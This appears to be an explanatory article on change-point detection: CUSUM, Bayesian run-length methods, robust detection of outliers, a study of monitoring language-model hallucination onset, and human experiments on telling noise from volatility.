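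The weak point in this sketch is its reliance on averages. Some records contain far more failures than usual and have much larger factors. These records become rare enough to ignore over long blocks, but they matter over short ones. The bound is therefore *asymptotic*, meaning that it becomes accurate in relative terms only as *γ* grows without limit.

CUSUM reaches the bound in the same limit. Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that a threshold of ln *γ* guarantees an ARL of at least *γ*. Before the change, a score starting from zero has a chance of at most 1/*γ* of climbing to ln *γ* before it falls back to zero, so the detector needs at least *γ* attempts on average. After the change, the score climbs by about *D* per call, so it reaches the threshold after about ln *γ*/*D* calls. Wang and Xie (2022) work through both parts of this argument in *Sequential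 change-point detection* and add a correction for *overshoot*, since the last failure usually carries the score past the threshold.

### How good is the formula at ordinary settings?

This estimate is too pessimistic when one false alarm per 1,000 calls is acceptable. A threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 calls before a false alarm, but for the price tool the average is roughly 14,000, with a worst-case delay of about 42 calls. Lowering the threshold to about 4.3 reduces the average to 1,000 and the delay to about 25 calls. For the rise from 30% to 50%, the delay is roughly 40 calls instead of 79. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM, with its threshold set to give exactly the required average, has the shortest possible delay by Lorden's measure. The minimum for the price tool is therefore about 25 calls, half what the three-in-a-row rule needs.

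The formula becomes more accurate only slowly as false alarms get rarer. At one false alarm per million calls, it gives a delay of 90 calls, while the best achievable delay is about 70. It is much better at predicting how much the delay grows as false alarms are made rarer. Halme and Koivunen simulated a bell curve whose mean shifts by half a standard deviation, and the delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, at the slope 1/*D* that the theory predicts. For the price tool, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 15 calls to the delay, whatever the starting point. This is far better than counting failures in a row, where the same improvement more than triples the delay.

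It can be reasonable to design a detector for a target other than Lorden's worst case. In the same simulation, CUSUM was best when the change came at the very start, but the Shiryaev-Roberts rule and Bayesian detectors were faster for later changes at the same ARL. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM keeps only the starting point with the strongest evidence. Bayesian detectors also use a hazard rate.

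### When the agent does not know the rates

All of this assumes that the agent knows both failure rates, which is seldom true. The price tool's CUSUM score drifts upwards when more than about 18.6% of calls fail, and downwards otherwise. If the rate rises only to 15%, the score keeps drifting down and the agent will probably miss the change for a very long time. If the tool's normal failure rate was actually 20% all along, the score drifts up and triggers a false alarm in fewer than 200 calls on average.

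Not knowing the new rate is the smaller problem. Lorden's 1971 solution was to calculate the score for every plausible new rate and every possible starting point, and use the highest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that for a broad class of distributions, the detection delay of this *generalised likelihood ratio* rule has the same leading term, ln *γ*/*D*, as that of a detector given the new rate. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the rule generally has to keep reworking old data. Wang and Xie report that a sliding window is enough if it covers at least ln *γ*/*D* outcomes, with *D* calculated for the smallest change worth detecting. To catch a rise from 10% to 20%, an agent would need to keep the outcomes of about 156 calls.

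Recognising a change takes more evidence when the agent is uncertain about the old distribution. Ram and Ramdas allow the old distribution to be any member of a set, and require the ARL to be at least *γ* for every member. The bound is then ln *γ* divided by the smallest divergence from the new distribution to any member of the set. The agent has to rule out every member, and the one most similar to the new distribution takes the longest.

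Suppose the agent knows only that the tool's normal failure rate is at most 10%. If the rate rises to 30%, the normal rate hardest to distinguish from it is exactly 10%, so the formula still gives 45 calls. If the agent knows only that the normal rate is at most 20%, the divergence falls to 0.028 nats and the formula gives about 245 calls. The tool fails 30% of the time in both cases, but the agent needs about 200 more calls in the second because its upper limit on the normal rate is looser.

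Ram and Ramdas also built a detector that reaches this bound for any outcomes between 0 and 1, such as quality scores, when the agent knows only that the old mean was at most *m*. It works like a collection of gamblers betting that the mean has risen. A gambler who stakes a fraction *λ* multiplies their money by

1 + *λ*(*x*/*m* − 1)

after each outcome *x*. While the true mean is at most *m*, no gambler can expect to profit. A new group of gamblers, with different values of *λ*, starts betting at every step, and the alarm sounds when their combined, weighted winnings reach *γ*. For the price tool with *m* = 0.1, the gambler with *λ* = 2/9 triples their money on each failure and keeps 78% of it on each success, which are exactly the likelihood ratios CUSUM uses. The detector needs no one to pick that value in advance, because the gamblers with nearby stakes soon dominate the total.

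If the mean rises by at least 0.2, the divergence is at least 0.08 nats whatever the shape of the distributions, so the leading term is at most about 86 outcomes. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent, so the guarantee would not hold for a congested network that produces failures in bursts.

### When even one false alarm is too many

An agent with an ARL of 1,000 has roughly a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within 1,000 calls. With any fixed threshold, that chance approaches 100% as the agent keeps running. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) therefore limits the probability of any false alarm over the whole period. It also replaces the average detection delay with *latency*, a number of steps that the delay exceeds only with a small chosen probability.

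They prove that the latency of any detector must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the period. Their modified CUSUM matches that growth by raising its threshold over time:

threshold at step *n* = ln(*ζ*(*r*) *nʳ* / *δ*)

Here *δ* is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, *r* is any number above 1, and *ζ*(*r*) is the constant 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + … that keeps the total risk below *δ*. With *r* = 2 and *δ* = 1%, the threshold is 18.9 by the thousandth call. The price tool's score would take about 123 calls to reach that level, so this protection against false alarms makes the delay a bit under three times the 45 calls needed with a threshold of ln 1,000.

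When both distributions are unknown, Huang and Veeravalli's detectors need a stretch of data from before the change, because an agent must have seen normal behaviour to recognise a departure from it. The amount of data needed still grows logarithmically, but the constants are very large. For pass-or-fail outcomes, a 20-point change, 10,000 calls and a 1% false-alarm limit, their formula requires about 7,400 calls before the change and allows about as many again to detect it. The total exceeds the 10,000 calls available, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer records, though the detectors may well do better in practice.

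### Detecting the start of a hallucination

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it sometimes stops reporting its sources and starts making things up. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treated the first invented token as a change-point and asked how soon a monitor could detect it. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. About 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed by an invented one, and invented passages lasted 11 tokens on average.

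The monitor used 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities the model gave to its own words and whether the source text supported them. Itkin estimated the divergence between invented and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats, more than twenty times the divergence for the price tool. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 1.3 tokens. A second estimation method gave 2.8 nats and a delay of about 1.6 tokens.

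No detector came close. On 2,700 test answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination, the fastest was a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from token to token) whose output fed a CUSUM score. It took an average of 11.5 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, compared with 31 for a simple linear classifier, but it caught only 24% of all onsets. A classifier that judged each token separately took 18 tokens and caught 40%. Averaging the delay over caught onsets alone therefore makes a detector that misses many of them look better than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer, the average delay for the CUSUM-like detectors was 56 to 66 tokens.

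Much of the gap comes from turning 33 measurements into one score. The network's score gained only 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5, which alone raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the score's slow response, since neighbouring values were strongly correlated and the usual formula assumes independence. Rescaling the network's confidence could not help, because multiplying every score by a constant multiplies the required threshold by the same constant. Measuring whether the model gave consistent answers when asked again added 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector was no faster. Most of the difference between faithful and invented text was in how widely the measurements varied, and a score based on a shift in their average captures little of that difference.

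The 1.3-token figure is uncertain. The 3.5-nat estimate assumes that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and a CUSUM built on the same assumption took about 41 tokens. Lorden's theory also assumes that a change lasts, but many invented passages would end before an 11-token delay had passed. One false alarm per 100 tokens is a high rate, roughly one per faithful answer, because answers average about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of faithful answers would require a rate about a hundred times lower, and the detectors missed most onsets even at the higher rate.

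## How can an agent keep a running belief about whether things have changed?

An agent can use CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm, but the CUSUM score isn't a probability and doesn't forecast the next call. To get both a probability and a forecast, the agent can apply Bayes' rule after every outcome and use the result as its starting belief for the next update.

### Two possible states

Suppose the agent knows that the price tool fails on 10% of calls or, after a permanent change, on 30%. The hazard rate *h* is 1 in 1,000. Let *p* be the agent's belief, after the previous call, that the change has happened. Before the next outcome, the agent adds the chance that the change has arrived since:

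*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

If the call fails, the new belief is

*p* = 0.3*p*′ / (0.3*p*′ + 0.1(1 − *p*′))

If it succeeds, 0.7 and 0.9 take the place of 0.3 and 0.1.

During a long run of successes, the belief settles near 0.35%. It never reaches zero, because the hazard rate adds a little suspicion before every call and each success removes only about a fifth of the total. Here is what a run of failures then does to the belief, at three hazard rates:

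| Failures in a row | *h* = 1/10,000 | *h* = 1/1,000 | *h* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035% | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 4.2% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 11.8% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 28.9% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 52.3% | 91.7% | 99.2% |

The failures are the same in every column, but the belief that the tool has changed passes 50% at the seventh, fifth or third failure, depending on the hazard rate. Making the hazard rate ten times higher moves that point about two failures earlier, so the timing depends heavily on the agent's prior assumption about how often tools change.

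The belief can also fall. At *h* = 1/1,000, ten successes after the fifth failure lower it from 55% to below 10%. The method is closely related to the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. When *h* is very small, dividing the odds of a change by *h* gives almost exactly that rule's score.

### Run lengths

The two-state version works only if the agent knows both failure rates and expects a single change. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) removed both restrictions by having the agent estimate the *run length*, which is the time since the last change. Fearnhead and Liu (2007) independently developed essentially the same method in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems*.

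The agent treats every possible run length *r* as a separate hypothesis, with a weight *w*(*r*) and a forecast based only on the last *r* outcomes. For pass-or-fail results, if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start of a run, the forecast probability of failure is (*f* + 1)/(*r* + 2), where *f* is the number of failures in those *r* calls. For a run of 100 calls with 10 failures, the forecast is 10.8%. If the last five calls all failed, the forecast for *r* = 5 is 86%.

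After each outcome, the agent

1. finds the probability *π*(*r*) that each hypothesis gave to that outcome;
2. lets each run grow by one step, with the new weight *w*(*r*) × *π*(*r*) × (1 − *H*);
3. adds up *w*(*r*) × *π*(*r*) × *H* over all the hypotheses and gives the total to run length zero;
4. divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1;
5. adds the outcome to the record of each surviving run.

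The agent forecasts the next call by taking the weighted average of all the separate forecasts, so it can make a sensible prediction without first deciding whether a change has happened.

*H* is the *hazard function*, the probability that a run ends now, given that it has lasted this long:

*H*(*τ*) = P(gap = *τ*) / P(gap ≥ *τ*)

The gap here is the time between two change-points. If changes are equally likely at every step, *H* is constant and equals the hazard rate. If the company behind the tool usually replaces its servers after about a month, *H* should be low just after a replacement and rise as the month nears its end.

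With a constant hazard rate *h*, the weight on run length zero is always exactly *h*, however surprising the latest outcome was, because the reset moves the same share of weight from every run length to zero. Evidence of a change appears from the next outcome onwards, as weight moves to short runs that forecast better than the long one. Some later versions place the reset just before the latest outcome, so that this outcome already counts towards the new run.

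An agent that doesn't know the new failure rate must allow for many possible rates. Suppose the old rate is firmly established at 10%. Five failures in a row are 243 times as probable under a known new rate of 30% as under the old rate. They are about 16,700 times as probable under a fresh run in which every rate is equally likely, since the tool may have broken down completely. Three failures in ten calls are 4.6 times as probable under the known 30% rate but only 1.6 times as probable under the fresh run. An agent that allows for every rate therefore detects breakdowns sooner but takes longer to detect milder deterioration.

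The same recursion works for other kinds of data, because the run-length calculation needs only a forecast from each hypothesis. Adams and MacKay used it to find changes in the average of borehole measurements, in the variability of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, and in the rate of fatal British coal-mining explosions between 1851 and 1962. For the last two, they compared the results with events such as the 1973 oil embargo and an 1887 mining law. They demonstrated the method on familiar data but did not count its hits and false alarms.

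The number of hypotheses increases by one at every step, so the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the record and the total work grows with its square. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely long runs once their combined weight falls below a limit such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on the typical run length. Fearnhead and Liu use resampling, similar to a particle filter, to keep a limited set of hypotheses. This makes the total work proportional to the length of the record but introduces small errors.

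### The reduced Bayesian model

Matthew Nassar and colleagues compressed the recursion much further in 2010. Their reduced Bayesian model keeps one estimate and moves it by a fraction of each prediction error, like a Kalman filter, but the learning rate depends on how surprising the outcome was. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, give the full equations. The learning rate is

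*α* = *Ω* + (1 − *Ω*)*τ*

*Ω*, the *change-point probability*, is the probability that a change happened just before this outcome. *τ*, the *relative uncertainty*, is the share of the forecast's variance that comes from not knowing the true average. If the agent is certain that a change happened, *α* is 1 and the agent replaces its old estimate with the new outcome. If it is certain that no change happened, *α* equals *τ*, the Kalman filter's learning rate.

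The change-point probability comes from Bayes' rule:

*Ω* = *hU* / (*hU* + (1 − *h*)*N*)

*U* is the probability density of the outcome if the average has just jumped to a random new value, and *N* is its density if nothing has changed. Suppose a tool's average response time can jump to anywhere between 0 and 300 milliseconds, with a hazard rate of 8%, and the agent's relative uncertainty is 0.1. (The range and hazard rate match those in Jepma and colleagues' model.) The learning rate then depends on the size of the error and on the standard deviation of the noise:

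| Prediction error | 10 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, noise of 10 ms | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Learning rate, noise of 25 ms | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

A 40-millisecond error makes the agent abandon nearly everything it believed about the steady tool but barely changes its estimate for the noisy one.

The agent must also update *τ*. With *s* for the noise variance and *δ* for the prediction error, the variance of its new estimate is

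*V* = *Ωs* + (1 − *Ω*)*τs* + *Ω*(1 − *Ω*)(*δ*(1 − *τ*))²

and the next *τ* is *V*/(*V* + *s*). The first term covers the case in which a change happened and only one outcome is relevant. The second covers the case in which nothing changed. The third is the distance between the two estimates those cases would give, squared and weighted by how undecided the agent is.

After an obvious change, *τ* becomes about 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on as long as nothing else surprising happens. These learning rates produce a plain average of all the outcomes since the change. *τ* therefore serves as a run length, and Bruckner and colleagues describe the model as replacing the whole distribution over run lengths with one expected run length. After an ambiguous surprise, the third term can push *τ* higher still. In the example with 10 milliseconds of noise, an error of 30 milliseconds gives a change-point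 probability of 31% and raises *τ* from 0.1 to 0.66. The next response then has a large effect, which is useful because it will help show whether the surprise was noise.

The reduced model estimates only whether a change happened at the latest step, so it can't revise its estimates for earlier steps. The full recursion can show that a change probably happened five steps ago. If the tool slows by 15 milliseconds, a typical response gives a change-point probability of about 2%. The full recursion can add up that weak evidence over several responses, but the reduced model's estimate mostly drifts towards the new average.

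*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) preserves more of the recursion by keeping several run lengths instead of one. Each has its own estimate and a fixed learning rate, and a version of the grow-or-reset calculation moves weight between them. With 18 run lengths, the average squared error was 0.041 for pass-or-fail data, compared with 0.037 for the full recursion. For a changing average, it was 16.4 compared with 13.9. Most of the benefit came from adding a second run length, because the agent can rely on the slow estimate in stable periods and the fast one after a change.

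### When one extreme outcome looks like a change

All of these methods can mistake a single outlier for a change. Suppose a tool answers in two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and after a change its new average could be anything up to a minute. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, a single response of 6.5 seconds makes a change more likely than not. If one response takes forty seconds, the odds in favour of a change exceed 10³⁰⁰ to 1, which no reasonable hazard rate could offset. When the next response takes two seconds, the agent infers a second change and starts learning about the tool from scratch.

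The calculation is correct for its assumptions, but the bell curve assigns almost no probability to a forty-second delay under the old regime. Switching to a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's *t*, allows for more extreme values but helps surprisingly little, as Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018) explain in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*. Heavier tails make the outlier more probable under both the old regime and the new one, and the belief depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

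Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, instead limit how much any one outcome can count. Their method divides the record into segments, gives each segment an average *m*, and looks for the division with the lowest total cost. Every segment costs a fixed penalty *B*, and each outcome *o* costs

min((*o* − *m*)², *L*²)

Beyond a distance *L*, the loss for an outcome stops growing, so the method treats a lone outlier as noise instead of giving it its own segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that a limit of this kind is necessary, because with any loss that keeps growing, even slowly, a sufficiently extreme outlier ends up in a segment of its own.

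The limit also sets a minimum delay, because a segment must be longer than *B*/*L*² outcomes before it is worth its penalty. Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the method on the borehole measurements that Adams and MacKay used, in which a sudden, lasting shift means the drill has reached a different layer of rock. Earlier researchers had usually removed the outliers first, which a driller can't do while drilling. With the outliers left in, the method detected all the obvious changes and did not report false changes at the clusters of bad readings. Its settings implied a minimum segment of about 18 readings, and it took 21 to 27 readings to detect most changes and 40 to detect the faintest. A higher *L* would shorten the delay but give outliers more influence. In simulations where the real segments were only slightly longer than the minimum, the method did badly because it could treat a whole segment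 as outliers.

This method returns a single best division of the record, with no measure of doubt. Knoblauch and colleagues put a similar limit inside the run-length recursion, so the agent still gets a belief. Ordinary Bayesian updating scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability density *f* that it gave to the outcome, and the logarithm falls without limit as *f* approaches zero. They replace it with a score from a measure called the *β-divergence*:

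score = *f*^*β* / *β* − (1/(1 + *β*)) ∫ *f*(*z*)^(1+*β*) d*z*

The first term can't fall below zero, so no outcome can count infinitely against a hypothesis. As *β* approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary updating.

With *β* = 0.15, a value that Knoblauch and colleagues use in a simulation, one response from the two-second tool can multiply the odds of a change by at most about 47. A forty-second response therefore raises the belief from the hazard rate of 0.1% to only about 4.5%. If the next response also takes forty seconds, the belief rises to about 92%. If it takes two seconds, the belief falls back below 0.1%. This keeps the agent from mistaking a single slow response for a change, but it has to wait for one more response to detect a real one.

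On the uncleaned borehole data, the most probable run length in the standard recursion dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90% of those apparent changes were false. When the standard version was instead used to select the most probable complete set of change-points, it still mislabelled eight outliers as changes. The robust version mislabelled none, and its squared prediction error was 10% lower. Knoblauch and colleagues also analysed nitrogen oxide levels at 29 monitoring stations in London, where the robust version found one change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. They counted over 90% of the standard version's changes as false, but there is no independent record of when the process changed.

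The β-divergence makes the updates slow because the agent has to approximate the belief within every run at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) avoids this with *score matching*, which fits a model by comparing the slope of its log-density with that of the data. The paper's version also gives less weight to extreme outcomes. For many common distributions, the updates are then simple formulas, and the program ran about ten times faster than the β-divergence version on the borehole data.

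In ten simulated records of 600 outcomes, each with six change-points and 2% outliers, the results were:

| | Robust score matching | Standard recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported changes that were real | 91% | 60% |
| Share of real changes found | 88% | 83% |
| Average delay, in outcomes | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The averages suggest that the robust method detects changes about half an outcome later than the standard one, but the delays varied too much over ten records to show whether robustness causes a delay. Altamirano and colleagues conclude that it does not. They also looked at the day in April 2013 when a hacked Associated Press account posted a false report of explosions at the White House, which made the Dow Jones index drop by about 150 points before recovering. The standard method detected three changes that day, while the robust method detected none. Both detected the lasting fall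 in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Altamirano and colleagues prove robustness only for the estimates within each run, so the evidence about false alarms comes mainly from the tests. They also used the complete record to set one part of the weighting. An agent in the middle of a task wouldn't have that record, but they found that the results were not very sensitive to this setting.

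The price tool's passes and failures contain no extreme values to cap, but a short outage can have the same effect as an outlier. Five failures during a two-minute network fault look exactly like the start of a lasting breakdown, and limiting each call's influence won't help much. The agent needs to either use a model in which failures can come in bursts or space out its retries so that one fault isn't counted five times.

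### The wrong hazard rate

An agent seldom knows how often its tools change. Suppose an agent using the two-state version raises an alarm whenever its belief that the tool has changed passes 50%, and the tool never changes. With a hazard rate of *h* = 1/1,000, it will raise a false alarm every 1,000 to 3,000 calls on average, and with *h* = 1/100, every 100 to 300. While nothing has changed, the outcomes don't move the odds of a change on average, but the hazard rate adds about *h* to them per call, so the agent raises false alarms roughly as often as it expects changes.

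Underestimating the hazard rate has a milder effect. If the estimate is ten times too low, the agent needs about two more failures in a row to conclude that the tool has changed, or about 15 more calls at the 30% failure rate. For a tool like this one, an underestimate is usually the less harmful mistake, unless changes are frequent or 15 more calls to a faulty tool would do serious harm.

The agent could try to learn the hazard rate. Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm needs fixed settings like this one in advance, which Caron, Doucet and Gottardo call a severe limitation. Their paper, *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*, extends the algorithm to estimate these settings as the data arrive. *A delta-rule approximation to Bayesian inference in change-point problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) describes a model with an extra level for cases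 where the frequency of changes is unknown. Change-points are rare, though, so the estimate improves slowly. Even if an agent could see every change-point, three changes in 3,000 calls would be compatible with any rate from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340.

An estimated hazard rate also depends on the model used to estimate it. When Wilson and colleagues fitted several models to the same people's predictions, the average hazard rate was 0.04 with the full recursion and 0.45 with the reduced Bayesian model. A hazard rate that makes one approximation perform well may be a poor estimate of how often the world changes.

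More frequent change doesn't always mean an agent should learn faster. Wilson and colleagues found that, for an agent with one fixed learning rate, the best rate rises with the hazard rate at first but falls towards zero when changes come at almost every step. When changes are that frequent, the last outcome is little help in predicting the next one, and the best guess is the long-run average across all regimes.

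### When the change is gradual

The run-length recursion assumes that the process stays the same within a run and then jumps to an unrelated state. Slow deterioration breaks the first assumption. If the price tool's failure rate rises from 10% by one percentage point a week, the two-state belief will mostly stay low until about the ninth week, when the failure rate passes 18.6% and the average call becomes evidence for the 30% hypothesis. The agent may then report a sudden change in a week when the failure rate rose by the same one point as in every other week.

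An agent that tracks run lengths can follow a gradual drift only by discarding old observations. Suppose a tool slows by one millisecond per call and the noise in its timing has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Averaging more calls reduces the noise but makes the estimate more out of date. The best compromise is to average the last five or six calls, which leaves a typical error of about 5.4 milliseconds in the estimate of the next call's expected duration. To keep the average that short, the agent has to infer one change after another, even though the tool has slowed at a steady rate.

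A Kalman filter assumes steady drift, so it also does badly when the environment jumps. Once settled, it moves its estimate by the same fraction of every error, although it should start again after a jump and hardly move after an outlier. Large errors deserve extra weight if the environment jumps, but not if it drifts steadily or is merely noisy.

The run-length calculation works with any forecast, so an agent can combine the two approaches by giving each run a trend or its own Kalman filter. Then only a break in the trend, or a movement too large for the drift, counts as a change-point. However, this flexibility can delay the detection of a small jump, because the trend or filter can adjust to fit it.

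The second assumption, that each new regime is unrelated to the old ones, matters when a tool alternates between two servers. The standard recursion estimates the server's failure rate from scratch after every switch, even if the agent has already used that server twenty times. An agent that stored its earlier estimates could recognise the old regime from a few calls, but it would need a model in which regimes can return.

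## Do people separate noise from change?

People generally learn faster when their surroundings change more often. Someone who separates noise from change must also learn more slowly when their surroundings are merely noisier, but it is less certain that people do this.

### Experiments that varied one factor

In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues asked people to choose between options whose chances of paying off sometimes switched. Bruckner and colleagues credit this work with the first evidence that people use a higher learning rate when switches are frequent. According to *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, the Behrens model tracks the probability of an outcome, its volatility, and how fast the volatility changes. The model has no separate quantity for noise, and the experiment did not vary noise independently. A learner who took every surprise as a sign of change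 would also have learned faster when switches were frequent, so the result can't show that people tell noise from change.

Matthew Nassar and colleagues varied noise in a 2010 study, and people's learning rates fell when the noise increased. But Pulcu and Browning point out that the noise in that task had a standard deviation of 5 or 10, while the average change was 100, so participants could recognise most changes from the size of a single error. They couldn't do that if noise and change produced surprises of similar size. In an experiment by Diederen and Schultz, a bar on the screen showed participants how noisy the outcomes were, so they didn't have to work it out.

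### The bird and the bucket

A better test varies volatility and noise independently and leaves people to infer both. Fang and Piray ran one online with 2,532 people. Each participant slid a bucket along a line to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved between drops (volatility), and wind blew the bags off course (noise). The instructions described both causes but not their strength. Participants played four blocks, one for each combination of high or low volatility and high or low noise, with a new bird and new weather each time.

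The position of the bucket shows where the participant thinks the next bag will land, so Fang and Piray could measure learning rates without assuming a model of the learner. They compared each move of the bucket with the miss before it, and used all the trials in a block to estimate one learning rate for that block.

On average, people's learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, as the theory recommends and as they had in an earlier sample of 643 people. But individuals varied a lot. Based on the reported test statistics, the average effect was only about 0.21 standard deviations across people for volatility and about 0.44 for noise. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about 58% of participants learned faster in the volatile blocks and about 67% learned more slowly in the noisy ones. Some of the others only appeared to adjust in the wrong direction because of measurement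 error, but we can't tell how many from the test statistics.

### Blind learners, or the ends of a range?

Fang and Piray looked for the stochasticity-blind and volatility-blind learners that the joint-estimation model predicts. They took two cut-offs from the earlier sample: its average volatility effect, which was positive, and its average noise effect, which was negative. They then sorted people as follows:

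| Group | Effect of volatility on learning rate | Effect of noise on learning rate | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Above the positive cut-off | Below the negative cut-off | 526 | 21% |
| Stochasticity-blind | Above the positive cut-off | Above the positive cut-off | 349 | 14% |
| Volatility-blind | Below the negative cut-off | Below the negative cut-off | 315 | 12% |

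The other 53% met none of these definitions. To count as either kind of blind learner, a participant had to respond correctly to one factor and in the wrong direction to the other.

Fang and Piray argue that this double requirement keeps measurement error from determining who belongs to which group. The group sizes don't strongly support that. If there were no distinct types, and the two effects varied independently along bell curves with equal spread, centred on the cut-offs, the same rule would put 25% of people in the intact group and 13% in each blind group, close to what Fang and Piray found. The 349 and 315 people could therefore be the ends of a continuous range, and some of them may have landed there because four short blocks gave a poor estimate of how they learn.

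The groups differed in their psychiatric symptoms, which is some evidence that the classification reflects a real difference between people. After the game, participants filled in 15 questionnaires, and their answers varied mainly along two dimensions. One, which Fang and Piray call Internalizing, consists mostly of anxiety and depression. The other, Externalizing, consists mostly of gambling, with smaller contributions from compulsive buying, problem gaming and alcohol use. Stochasticity-blind learners scored higher on Internalizing than volatility-blind learners, and lower on Externalizing.

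These differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each blind group, the stochasticity-blind person would have the higher anxiety and depression score about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This difference is too small for the bucket game to be used to tell who is anxious. On Internalizing, the difference between the two blind groups was statistically significant, but the difference among all three groups was not.

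The results change somewhat when all 2,532 people are included. Higher Externalizing scores were associated with a weaker response to volatility, as predicted. Higher Internalizing scores were associated with faster learning in general, but not with an abnormal response to noise. Each of these two associations accounts for about 0.5% of the variation between people.

Fang and Piray then invited participants back to play two simpler games, and analysed data from 723 of them. In one, players guessed which side of a beach a sea lion had left treasure on. In the other, they avoided the side where a turtle had brought jellyfish. The animal sometimes switched sides, and waves sometimes moved what it had left. Learning rates again rose with volatility and fell with noise. This is weaker evidence than the bucket results, because Fang and Piray had to infer the learning rates by fitting a model that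 already estimates both quantities. The link between Externalizing and a weak response to volatility appeared in both games. The link between Internalizing and fast learning was clear only in the game about avoiding losses. These results show that the links extend to other tasks, but they don't test whether the links hold in other people, because the players came from the original sample.

### People who adjusted to change but not to noise

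Pulcu and Browning got a different result with 70 people in a laboratory. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes, and each shape came with a win and a loss of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75 pence) every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, the standard deviation was 35 pence instead of 5. Pulcu and Browning chose values that made noise and change produce a similar range of outcomes, so participants had to use the order of the outcomes to tell noise from change.

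Participants' learning rates rose with volatility, but noise had no overall effect on them. In the stable blocks, noise raised the learning rate, so participants responded to it as if the amounts had changed. The outcomes contained enough information to distinguish noise from volatility, because a Bayesian model given the same outcomes raised its learning rate with volatility and lowered it with noise.

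Pulcu and Browning's explanation is that people do adjust to noise as they perceive it, but perceive it imprecisely. To test this, they reduced the number of levels of volatility and noise that the Bayesian model could distinguish. The full version considers up to 20 levels of each, and the coarsest considers only two, "high" and "low". They fitted the numbers of levels to each participant's choices, and the best fit usually had fewer levels for noise than for volatility. The coarse model often classified noisy trials as volatile. When Pulcu and Browning sorted the trials by the coarse model's estimates instead of the true settings, participants' learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, as they should.

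Pulcu and Browning fitted the coarse model to the same choices it was supposed to explain, which they acknowledge is circular. They offer two checks. A model with a coarse estimate of the average amount, instead of coarse estimates of noise and volatility, did not reproduce the participants' behaviour. And in the 36 people whose pupils they measured, the coarse model's noise estimate accounted for some variation in pupil size that the full model's did not, though this result was only just at the usual threshold for significance.

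A third result helps reconcile the experiments. When Pulcu and Browning gave the coarse model the outcomes from Nassar's task, it lowered its learning rate as noise increased, as Nassar's participants had. The same model can therefore handle noise well when changes are ten times larger than the noise, and badly when the two are about the same size.

### Why the experiments disagree

McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, also found no drop in learning rate under noise. Their participants looked for a coin under one of two cups. The better cup held it 75% of the time in low-noise blocks and 65% in high-noise ones, and the cups swapped roles three or seven times in 135 trials. McCoy and Lawson ran the experiment with 80 people, then preregistered a repeat and analysed data from 152.

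| Experiment | People | Did the instructions name a separate source of noise? | Learning rate when volatility rises | Learning rate when noise rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Piray, bucket | 2,532 | Yes | Rises | Falls |
| Fang and Piray, beach games | 723 | Yes | Rises | Falls |
| Pulcu and Browning | 70 | No | Rises, mainly when noise is low | No overall change |
| McCoy and Lawson, first experiment | 80 | No | Rises when noise is low | Rises after wins when volatility is low |
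| McCoy and Lawson, second experiment | 152 | No | Rises after losses when noise is low | No clear change |

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Fang and Piray told people about the wind and the waves, so participants could explain a surprise without assuming that something had changed. The other two teams told people that the best option could change and did not describe a separate source of noise. People who have heard only about change may be more inclined to interpret surprises as change. But this is a guess, because none of the three teams compared the same task with and without an explanation of the noise.

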